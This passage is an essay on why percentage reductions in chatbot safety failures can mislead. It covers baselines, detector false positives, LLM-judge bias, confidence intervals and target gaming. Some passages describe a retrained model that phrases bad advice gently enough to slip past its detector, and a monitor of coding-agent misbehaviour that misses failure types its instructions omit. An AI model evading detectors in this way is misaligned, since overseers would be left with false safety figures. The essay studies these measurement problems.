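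### Comparing with other companies' systems

A baseline doesn't have to be the developer's own model. *AILuminate*, for example, grades chatbots against a reference score from other developers' models, with a separate grade for each of 12 hazards as well as an overall one. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* lists the cut-offs for each hazard in English, and MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* does the same for an unfinished Chinese version. The cut-offs for suicide and self-harm are very different:

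| Grade | Rate of violating responses compared with the reference | English | Chinese demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed ceiling) | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to 0.5 times | up to 7.5% | up to 23.3% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 7.5% to 22.4% | 23.3% to 69.7% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 22.4% to 44.7% | 69.7% to 100% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 44.7% or more | practically out of reach |

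These cut-offs imply a reference rate of about 15% in English and 47% in Chinese. A system that gave violating responses to half of the self-harm prompts would be "Poor" on the English scale and "Good" on the Chinese one. Because three times 47% is more than 100%, a system could fail nine out of ten Chinese prompts and still be "Fair". The prompts and the detector differ between the two versions, so the same rate doesn't necessarily mean the same behaviour. But a reader who sees only "Good" can't tell that the grade can cover a failure rate of 60%.

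The reference can also change over time. If it improves from 15% to 8%, a system that stays at 7% drops from "Very Good" to "Good". MLCommons intends something like this, and writes in *AILuminate* that it expects the reference to improve and the standard to rise with it. This is useful to a buyer choosing between chatbots today, because a fixed pass mark can become too easy as the industry improves. For a developer tracking its own progress, though, a change of grade could come from its own system, the reference, or both.

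The same ambiguity arises between languages. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b as "Very Good" in English but "Good" in French. Gemma may have given worse answers in French, or the reference may have given better ones.

MLCommons ties each official AILuminate score to a particular version of the benchmark (*What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). Its rules require anyone who quotes a top-level grade to also give the language, the version number and the date they retrieved it. A company quoting a percentage reduction could give the same details for its baseline.

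For attacks on a model's safeguards, MLCommons is developing a benchmark that uses each system as its own baseline, measuring how much safety declines from ordinary test prompts to attacks. This separates resistance to attacks from general safety, but it can favour systems that were less safe to begin with. Suppose one system goes from 2% violating responses to 12% under attack, and another goes from 20% to 25%. The second system declines half as much, by 5 percentage points rather than 10, but attacks on it succeed about twice as often.

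### When the scoring changes

The baseline can also mislead if a team changes its definition of a bad response between measurements. Suppose the chatbot team's detector flagged 4% of the old model's responses, and the team then narrows the definition for good reasons. Under the new definition, the detector would flag 2% of the same old responses. If it flags 1.2% of the new model's responses, the reduction is 70% against the original 4% but 40% against the rescored 2%. Broadening the definition has the opposite effect and can hide a real improvement.

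Sometimes the baseline and the later result don't share a scale. MLCommons' 2024 *AI Safety v0.5 Benchmark Report* rates systems from "High Risk" to "Low Risk", while a later version of the benchmark uses grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". A move from "Moderate Risk" to "Good" can't be expressed as a percentage reduction.

OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its guidelines and tools keep changing. Developers should replace a bad definition even if that interrupts a trend line. To compare models under the new definition, they can rescore the old model's saved responses, or run the old model again if the prompts have changed too. OpenAI reran an old model when it tested the August model on its new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests. To make such comparisons, a developer has to keep the old model, or at least its responses,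 after it stops offering the model to users.

### The trouble with dividing by the baseline

Even a well-chosen baseline is measured with some error, and that error carries over into any percentage reduction calculated from it. If a team finds 10 flagged responses before retraining and 3 after, the reduction is 70%. But with such small numbers, the first count could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance, which would make the reduction 57% or 77%.

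Statisticians have studied a version of this problem in clinical trials. Vickers (2001), in *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome*, simulated trials in which researchers measure an outcome such as pain before and after treatment, and compared four ways of analysing the results. One used each patient's percentage change. Another, analysis of covariance, used the baseline to predict each patient's final score and checked whether treated patients did better than predicted.

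The analyses differed in *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect. When the correlation between patients' scores before and after was 0.5, Vickers found a power of 67% for percentage change and 82% for analysis of covariance. Percentage change did worse than even comparing final scores alone, which had a power of about 70%. When the correlation was 0.8, percentage change and analysis of covariance had nearly equal power, at 97% and 99%.

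These figures don't transfer directly to a comparison of two models, since a safety team usually calculates one percentage from two overall rates rather than one for each patient. The closest equivalent is to calculate a percentage for each topic and average them. Suppose flagged responses fall from 100 to 30 on one topic and rise from 1 to 3 on another. The changes are −70% and +200%, so the average is a 65% increase, although the total fell from 101 to 33. The rare topic has more effect on the average because its baseline is small. If the team wants a single figure for the change in flagged responses, it should add up the counts across topics before calculating the percentage.

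*What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* gives another reason to look at final scores: patients have to live with the pain they still have, not with the change. ChatGPT's users likewise have to live with the failures that remain. On OpenAI's automated tests, the update cut failures by 89% for psychosis and by only 61% for self-harm, yet the new model's failure rates were almost the same, at 8% and 9%. Most of the difference between the two reductions comes from the August model having failed much more often on psychosis.

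Medical researchers still use percentage reductions despite these problems. Epilepsy trials use the percentage fall in each patient's seizure frequency as a main outcome, as *Patterns of seizure frequency reduction in clinical trial participants* describes. But researchers also calculate this percentage for patients on a placebo, and judge the drug by the difference between the two groups.

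## How errors in flagging distort the result

So far, the calculations have mostly treated a flagged response as a bad one. But detectors flag some acceptable responses and miss some bad ones. These mistakes can make a real 70% reduction look like a 6% reduction, and can make flags fall by 74% when the model hasn't improved.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of bad responses it flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses it flags by mistake. If a is the true share of bad responses, then, in the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues apply to tests of jailbreaks:

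flagged rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term is the bad responses that the detector catches, and the second is the false alarms.

Suppose retraining lowers the true rate of bad responses from 10% to 3%, a 70% reduction. The detector catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. Before retraining, it flags 10.8% of responses (0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%), and afterwards it flags 4.64% (0.9 × 3% + 0.02 × 97%). The measured reduction is 57%, so a team with a 70% target would record a failure despite having met it.

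The missed responses aren't to blame for this. If the detector had caught only half of the bad responses but raised no false alarms, the flagged rate would have fallen from 5% to 1.5%, which is exactly 70%. As with *AILuminate*'s ratios, the distortion comes from the false alarms. If both error rates stay the same, then:

measured reduction = true reduction × (1 − FPR / old flagged rate)

The distortion is much worse when bad responses are rare. Suppose the true rate falls from 0.1% to 0.03%, again by 70%, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of only 1%. The flagged rate falls from 1.09% to 1.03%, a reduction of about 6%, because nearly all the flags are false alarms both before and after the retraining. Even eliminating bad responses would have reduced the flagged rate by only 8%, so no intervention could have met a 70% target with this detector.

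This is another reason to test on hard prompts. If the true rate on those prompts falls from 50% to 15%, the same detector shows a reduction of 68%, close to the true 70%.

Engineers usually describe detectors by their precision and recall. *Recall* is another name for the true-positive rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are actually bad, and it depends on how common bad responses are as well as on the detector. In the example with a 2% FPR, precision drops from 83% to 58% after the retraining, only because there are fewer bad responses to find. So a team that reviews its flags after a successful intervention should expect a larger share of false alarms than before.

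Before OpenAI can grade any responses, it has to find the conversations in which a user may be in distress. If 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 90 relevant messages in every million, along with about 10,000 irrelevant ones. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the relevant messages.

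### When the errors change with the model

The formula for the measured reduction assumes that the detector works equally well on both models. Suppose the true rate stays at 10%, but the retrained chatbot phrases its bad advice more gently, so the detector catches only 20% of bad responses instead of 90%. If the FPR stays at 0.5%, the flagged rate falls from 9.45% to 2.45%, a reduction of 74%. The team has met its 70% target even though the chatbot gives bad advice as often as before. This can happen unintentionally, but training against a detector makes it more likely.

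A detector can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. Yet it flags 46% of the first system's answers as harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A developer who replaced the second system with the first would measure a 23% reduction in harmful answers, even though the two systems are equally unsafe.

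An experiment on writing style shows that real detectors can behave this way. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human raters, and had a language model rewrite them as stories. A new round of human labelling agreed completely with the original labels. The researchers then ran four detectors on both versions, each of them a language model built to recognise harmful content. Their published error rates imply these numbers of flags:

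| Detector | Flags on the original responses | Flags on the stories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55 | 39 | −29% |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 | −43% |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 | −15% |
| LLaMA Guard | 54 | 58 | +7% |

The number of harmful responses was 50 throughout. This is a small sample, and few chatbots switch to storytelling between versions. But a safety intervention for people in distress is supposed to change how the chatbot talks, so we shouldn't assume that a detector's error rates will stay the same.

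A change in style can also hide a real improvement. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for making models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests. When human annotators checked 500 verdicts by the paper's language-model judge, they found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention. A good response to someone talking about self-harm is close to this. Suppose the chatbot team's retraining lowers the true rate from 10% to 3%, but also teaches the model to give many more such responses, so the FPR rises from 2% to 8%. With a TPR of 90%, flags fall by only 3%.

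Something similar seems to have happened in the GPT-5.5 system card. On OpenAI's test of hateful content, the failure rate appeared to more than double, from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate disallowed content, and its policies permit such translation. The card also reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts in ordinary ChatGPT use, and warns that removing users' identities may cause false positives that affect the two models differently.

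OpenAI deserves credit for checking the hate result, but a developer has much more reason to investigate a score that gets worse than one that gets better. If a team looks for false alarms after bad results but not for misses after good ones, its published reductions will tend to be too large.

### What different detectors miss

A word list is the simplest detector, and it always classifies the same text the same way, but it ignores meaning. A list that includes "overdose" would flag a response that warns against one, and would miss a response that tells a user nobody would notice if they were gone. Fixed rules can also work better for some models than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based detector and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

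Classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they can recognise harmful responses that contain no forbidden words, but they do worse on text unlike those examples. Even on the original responses in the storytelling experiment, the four detectors missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the rest. Two teams could therefore use well-known detectors on the same model and report very different rates.

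The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of jailbreaks against four open models. Human labelers judged only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful to be harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other detectors did little better than chance at separating harmful responses from harmless ones. On samples with equal numbers of each, the HarmBench detector's accuracy on responses to unmodified harmful requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

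The title probably overstates how bad these detectors are in normal use. The study included only responses that the first judge had already flagged, so it left out the plain refusals that any detector gets right. Some of the attacks also tried thousands of variations on a request, which gives a judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. But the study is a good reason not to rely on agreement between detectors, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

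A general-purpose language model can apply written instructions, which makes it attractive as a judge of something as hard to define as encouraging self-harm, but it may not follow them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges, both general models and specialised safety models. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe. So if the chatbot team rewrites its definition of a bad response, it can't assume the judge is using the new one.

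According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are also generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. An intervention could therefore appear to work best on the harms the judge recognises most easily. Different judges in the study often gave conflicting verdicts on the same input.

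An answer's tone can also distort flagging. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how 11 judge models decided which of two sources was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently harder to sway, and combining several judges' verdicts reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A chatbot that has learned to begin with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" might benefit from this bias even if the rest of its answer is no better.

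A judge may also miss types of failure that its instructions don't mention. OpenAI tested this with the monitor it uses to find misbehaviour by its coding agents. It took cases that the monitor had rated severe, deleted the relevant type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at least moderately serious, but fewer than half severe. At the time, OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read the cases rated severe, so they would have been less likely to see a new kind of failure.

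For conversations about mental health, the most obvious alternative to a classifier is a clinician. Clinicians can recognise risks that a classifier has no examples of, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. When OpenAI's clinicians rated responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Part of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each picked "desirable" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of responses.

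If every response has a correct rating, and clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate on good and bad responses, an agreement rate of 74% means that each clinician is right about 85% of the time, which gives a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15%. With these error rates, a true fall from 30% to 10% would appear as a fall from 36% to 22%, a reduction of 39% rather than 67%. This may be one reason why the clinicians' ratings in the October 2025 update showed smaller reductions than the other measurements.

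There may not always be a correct rating, though. Two experienced psychiatrists can disagree about whether a chatbot should mention a crisis line immediately or ask another question first, without either being wrong. Then there isn't a single true rate for the detector to estimate. A developer can have several clinicians rate each response and use the majority view, but it should also report how the reduction changes if a single objection is enough to count a response as bad.

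### Correcting the flagged rate

If a team knows the detector's error rates, it can run the formula backwards to estimate the true rate:

a = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes the detector is better than guessing, meaning that the TPR is higher than the FPR. To find the error rates, the team has people label a sample of responses, called the *calibration set*, and compares their labels with the detector's.

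In the example where the true rate fell from 10% to 3%, subtracting the 2% of false alarms from each flagged rate and dividing by 0.88 recovers both true rates exactly. For the chatbot that only changed its phrasing, the correction works only if the team measures the TPR again on the new model's responses. With the new TPR of 20%, the corrected rate is 10%, which is the true rate. If the team reuses the old TPR of 90%, the correction makes the result worse, giving a rate of 2.2% and increasing the apparent reduction from 74% to 78%.

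Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this using exam questions with an answer key. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

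The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. A different method, which relies mainly on the human labels and uses the judge to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. A safety team that borrows a detector's published error rates takes the same risk, although these weren't safety tests.

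The correction is also fragile when bad responses are rare, because the flagged rate is then close to the FPR. The chatbot team's flagged rate fell from 4% to 1.2%. If the FPR is the same for both models, the TPR cancels out and the true reduction is:

true reduction = 1 − (new flagged rate − FPR) / (old flagged rate − FPR)

With an FPR of 0.5%, the true reduction is 80%. But suppose the team estimated that 0.5% from 5 false alarms among 1,000 acceptable responses. The count could easily have been 2 or 8 by chance, which would put the estimated reduction at 74% or 88%. To estimate the FPR to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would need labels for about 19,000 acceptable responses, and as many again to check the FPR on the other model.

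Fewer human labels are needed when failures are common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the test results. In one of their examples, an LLM judge marks 30% of responses as correct, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. They suggest using a small pilot sample to find out which of the two error rates needs more labels. But their method treats human judgement as the truth, so it can't resolve disagreements between clinicians.

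Correcting for detector errors helps little when the detector flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and in one part of the study it flagged no cases. When a detector flags nothing, the correction formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. If a detector with a TPR of 20% and no false alarms flags none of 1,000 responses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

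A team can notice a large problem without a precise correction. In the example where only the phrasing changed, about 8% of the new model's unflagged responses are bad, compared with 1% of the old model's. Someone who read 200 unflagged responses from each model would find about 16 bad ones from the new model and 2 from the old one. Reading them would take a few hours and would show that the 74% reduction wasn't real.

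### Facebook and the hate speech it didn't find

Facebook's "proactive detection rate" for hate speech is a well-known example of a detection figure that left out the misses, in this case hate speech the company failed to remove. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines the rate as the share of the hate speech Facebook removed that it had found before a user reported it. The rate was 23.6% at the end of 2017. By October 2021 it was over 97%, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), in which the company's head of integrity responded to press criticism.

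That month, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents indicating that Facebook removed only "a low-single-digit percentage" of posts that broke its rules, according to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. Kissane writes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* that the highest removal rate for hate speech in the whistleblower's disclosures was 5%, and quotes a document that puts the rate of action in Afghanistan at 0.23%.

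Both figures can be true. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40 of them, 39 of which it found without a user report. Its proactive rate is 97.5%, but it has removed only 4% of the hate speech. The other 960 posts don't affect the proactive rate because its denominator includes only posts that Facebook removed. They do lower recall, which is easy to confuse with the proactive rate. The proactive rate would even rise if users stopped reporting posts.

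Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should judge Facebook by *prevalence*, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost 50% in three quarters, to about 0.05%. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* reports that Facebook's spokesman also objected that the low removal figures left out other measures, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. This is a reasonable defence, because a hateful post that hardly anyone sees probably does less damage than one that spreads.

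Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because it includes hate speech that Facebook failed to remove. But reviewers still have to decide which viewed posts are hateful, and when so few are, even a few mistakes matter. If the true prevalence were 0.05% and reviewers wrongly labelled 0.05% of acceptable views as hate speech, the measured prevalence would be about twice the true one. A real fall of 50% would then appear as a fall of about 25%.

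## What a fixed cut-off does

Even with a perfect detector, the chatbot team could meet its 70% target by luck. Suppose it tests the old and new models on 10,000 responses each, and flags fall from 100 to 28, a 72% reduction. The retraining passes. If three more of the new model's responses had been bad, the reduction would have been 69% and the retraining would have failed.

### The interval around a reduction

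The team has seen only a sample of what each model might write, and another 10,000 responses would give slightly different counts. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a ratio of two rates, the usual method works with logarithms, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise far above one:

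ratio of rates = 28 / 100 = 0.28

standard error of its logarithm = √(1/28 + 1/100 − 1/10,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.213

interval for the ratio = 0.28 × e^(±1.96 × 0.213) = 0.184 to 0.425

Subtracting these from 1 gives a reduction between 57% and 82%, so the true reduction could easily be well below or well above the target.

The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of flags, even when the number of responses stays at 10,000:

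| Flags, old model | Flags, new model | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 70% | 63% to 75% |
| 100 | 28 | 72% | 57% to 82% |
| 10 | 3 | 70% | −9% to 92% |

The formula is rough for counts as small as 3, but a fall from 10 flags to 3 is compatible with a new model that is slightly worse than the old one.

These intervals cover only random sampling variation. They assume responses are independent, and they don't account for detector errors or badly chosen prompts. If both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, a calculation that pairs the responses by prompt would give a narrower interval.

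The team could require the whole interval to lie above 70%. If the original model had 100 flags, the new model could then have at most 18, an observed reduction of 82%. This makes lucky passes less likely, but it also rules out many good interventions. A retraining with a true reduction of 80% would pass only about 38% of the time, and the team would need a test nearly three times as large to raise that chance to 80%.

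As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for COVID-19 vaccines to have an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with a suitably adjusted confidence interval whose lower end was above 30%. Vaccine efficacy is also a percentage reduction, the fall in the rate of disease compared with people who got a placebo. The chatbot team could similarly require an estimated reduction of at least 70%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 50%. The fall from 100 flags to 28 would pass, but the fall from 10 to 3 would not.

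### Passing by trying again

If the true reduction is exactly 70%, the new model will average 30 flags for every 100 from the old one. Chance pushes the result above or below the line about equally often, so the retraining passes about half the time. A team that makes five independent attempts, each with a true reduction of 70%, has a much better chance that at least one passes:

1 − 0.5^5 = 0.97, or 97%

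Weaker interventions can also pass if a team tries enough of them. A retraining with a true reduction of 60% has about an 8% chance of passing a single test, but if a team makes five such attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. The best result will also overstate the true reduction. Among five interventions with a true reduction of 70%, the highest measured reduction will average about 77%.

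This can happen without anyone cheating. Engineers normally train several versions of a model and keep the best, and they rerun tests for good reasons, such as a bug in the first run. A team that looks at five detectors or five months of traffic also gets five attempts to meet the target, though the attempts aren't fully independent if they count some of the same responses. The more the attempts overlap, the less the extra ones help.

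The FDA had the same worry about vaccines, warning that without strict enough criteria, the risk of deploying a weak vaccine would grow with the number of vaccines in late-stage trials. For a safety team, the risk grows with the number of candidate fixes. If the team retests the winning version once on fresh prompts and counts only that result, an intervention with a true reduction of 60% has to pass by chance twice, and the chance that one of five such interventions passes falls from about a third to about 3%.

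### When a test finds nothing

A new model with no flags has achieved a 100% reduction, however small the test was. The true rate is probably above zero, and there is a simple way to estimate how far above. If the model fails with probability p on each of n independent prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

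upper limit ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They state it for samples of more than 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and puts low-risk patients in ordinary beds instead. None of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest, but by the rule of three the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

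Similarly, if the chatbot team finds no failures on 300 prompts, the failure rate could still be about 1%. If the old model's rate was also 1%, retraining that changed nothing would still appear to cut failures by 100% about one time in twenty.

Fixed ceilings have a similar problem when the test finds a few failures. In Anthropic's example of a good criterion, a content filter passes with at most nine toxic outputs in 10,000 trials. But if the test finds nine, the true rate could be as high as about 0.16%, above the 0.1% ceiling. To be 95% confident that the true rate is under the ceiling, a developer could accept at most four toxic outputs.

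### How many prompts a rare harm needs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of calculation to AI safety tests. Kaur works at a security firm, APIsec, and released the paper in July 2026 as a preprint. One question is how many prompts a team needs to tell that a new model is safer than an old one. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, the standard formula is:

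prompts per model = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.645 limits the risk of declaring an improvement by mistake to 5%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Kaur reports that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which checks for a change in either direction, needs 4,670.

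The same formula gives much larger numbers for rarer failures:

| Old failure rate | Prompts per model to detect a halving | Prompts per model to detect a 70% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 3,700 | about 1,600 |
| 0.1% | about 37,000 | about 16,000 |
| 0.01% | about 371,000 | about 164,000 |

A test of this size can usually show that the rate fell, but showing that it fell by at least 70% takes a larger one. Public tests are much smaller. The eight that Kaur examined range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, and at a starting rate of 1%, none has an 80% chance of detecting a halving. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has about a 23% chance. The eight tests don't all measure the same thing (one measures over-refusal), so these figures reflect the tests' sample sizes rather than their quality.

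Small tests can be more useful for putting a limit on one model's failure rate. If a model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur argues that critics who dismiss such results go too far. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. Even one failure would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would average about five. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so someone who thought those two rates equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of the lower one only to about 56%.

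All of these figures assume independent prompts. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. This calculation is approximate, but related prompts always make a clean result more likely by chance.

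Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and reported how many prompts failed, not how many of the 1,640 responses did. A reader therefore can't work out the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses.

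For very rare harms, a team may learn more from better attempts than from more prompts. Suppose a skilled tester would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by this tester multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a team would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, even if it involves a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies before it. The 90% and 10% are invented, and to find the real figures a team would have to try the tester on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

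The preprint's arithmetic is standard, and recalculating it gives the same results. The assumed failure rates are weaker, as Kaur acknowledges, because developers publish few reliable estimates. A team can use the formulas to plan a test, but it must first guess the old model's failure rate or estimate it with a small pilot.

### What targets did to English hospitals

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, but people also change what they do when they know where the cut-off is. The English health service is a well-documented example. From 2001, the government published annual star ratings for hospitals and other health organisations, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes both what improved under this system and how organisations gamed it.

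The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, a reduction of 77%, even though more people were using the departments. In March 2003, official figures showed almost nobody in England waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%.

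From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but a few years later some still reached only about 40%. After the government made this a key target for the star ratings in 2002, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The 75% figure was already years old by then, so the improvement probably came from the consequences of missing it.

Other evidence suggests that official figures overstated some of the progress. In patient surveys, the share of people who reported spending more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 31% in 2002/03 to 23% in 2004/05, a reduction of about a quarter. Patients may misjudge their waits, and the survey dates don't exactly match the official ones, but this reduction is much smaller than the official 77%.

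In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared England with Scotland to separate the effect of the waiting-list targets from other changes. They found that the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days, with larger cuts among the longest waits. They found no evidence that hospitals had neglected emergency patients, provided worse care, or reordered their lists to treat patients close to the limit first.

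### Effort near the line

A cut-off can draw effort towards the cases that are easiest to move across it. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between 2011 and 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

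The number of patients leaving the department rose sharply just before the four-hour mark. Because there were no systematic records from before the policy, the researchers estimated what waits would have been without it. They fitted a smooth curve to waits of under three hours and over six hours and forty minutes, which they assumed the target hadn't affected, and used it to estimate the waits in between. On this estimate, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it cut from over four hours to under four.

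Some of the behaviour behind this spike looks like gaming. Doctors admitted more patients to hospital wards, apparently to meet the target, and the extra patients received little treatment. But Gruber and colleagues estimate that deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients affected, mostly because waits were shorter. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers worked, puts this at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost similar to what the health service normally accepts for such a benefit. The estimate depends on the smooth curve and on the assumption that the patients hospitals moved forward were typical of those who would have waited longer. The researchers checked the second assumption against characteristics such as age and found little difference.

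So effort near a cut-off can do a lot of good if the cases near it matter. The chatbot team could likewise concentrate on responses that are only just bad enough to flag. Rewording these slightly may be the quickest way to remove 70% of flags, but it may not help users much, and it leaves the worst responses unchanged.

A target can also draw effort away from things it leaves out. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an underestimate. Hospitals also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency department waits, so the figures were better than usual.

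There is less evidence that people stop trying once they have met a target. Bevan and Hood think ambulance services aimed to meet the 75% target without exceeding it. But hospital managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible through within four hours, even after meeting the required share.

A team has more reason to hold back if its next target depends on its current result. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. It was common in the Soviet Union, where planners based each year's production targets on the previous year's output. Bevan and Hood quote a 1958 description of Soviet factories: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Percentage-reduction targets have the same effect if each release is measured against the previous one. Under a 70% target, a chatbot with a 4% failure rate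 must get down to 1.2%, then 0.36%, then about 0.11%. A team that reaches 0.6% in the first round has to reach 0.18% in the second, so it could make its next target easier to meet by saving some improvements for later.

### Definitions and choices that shift

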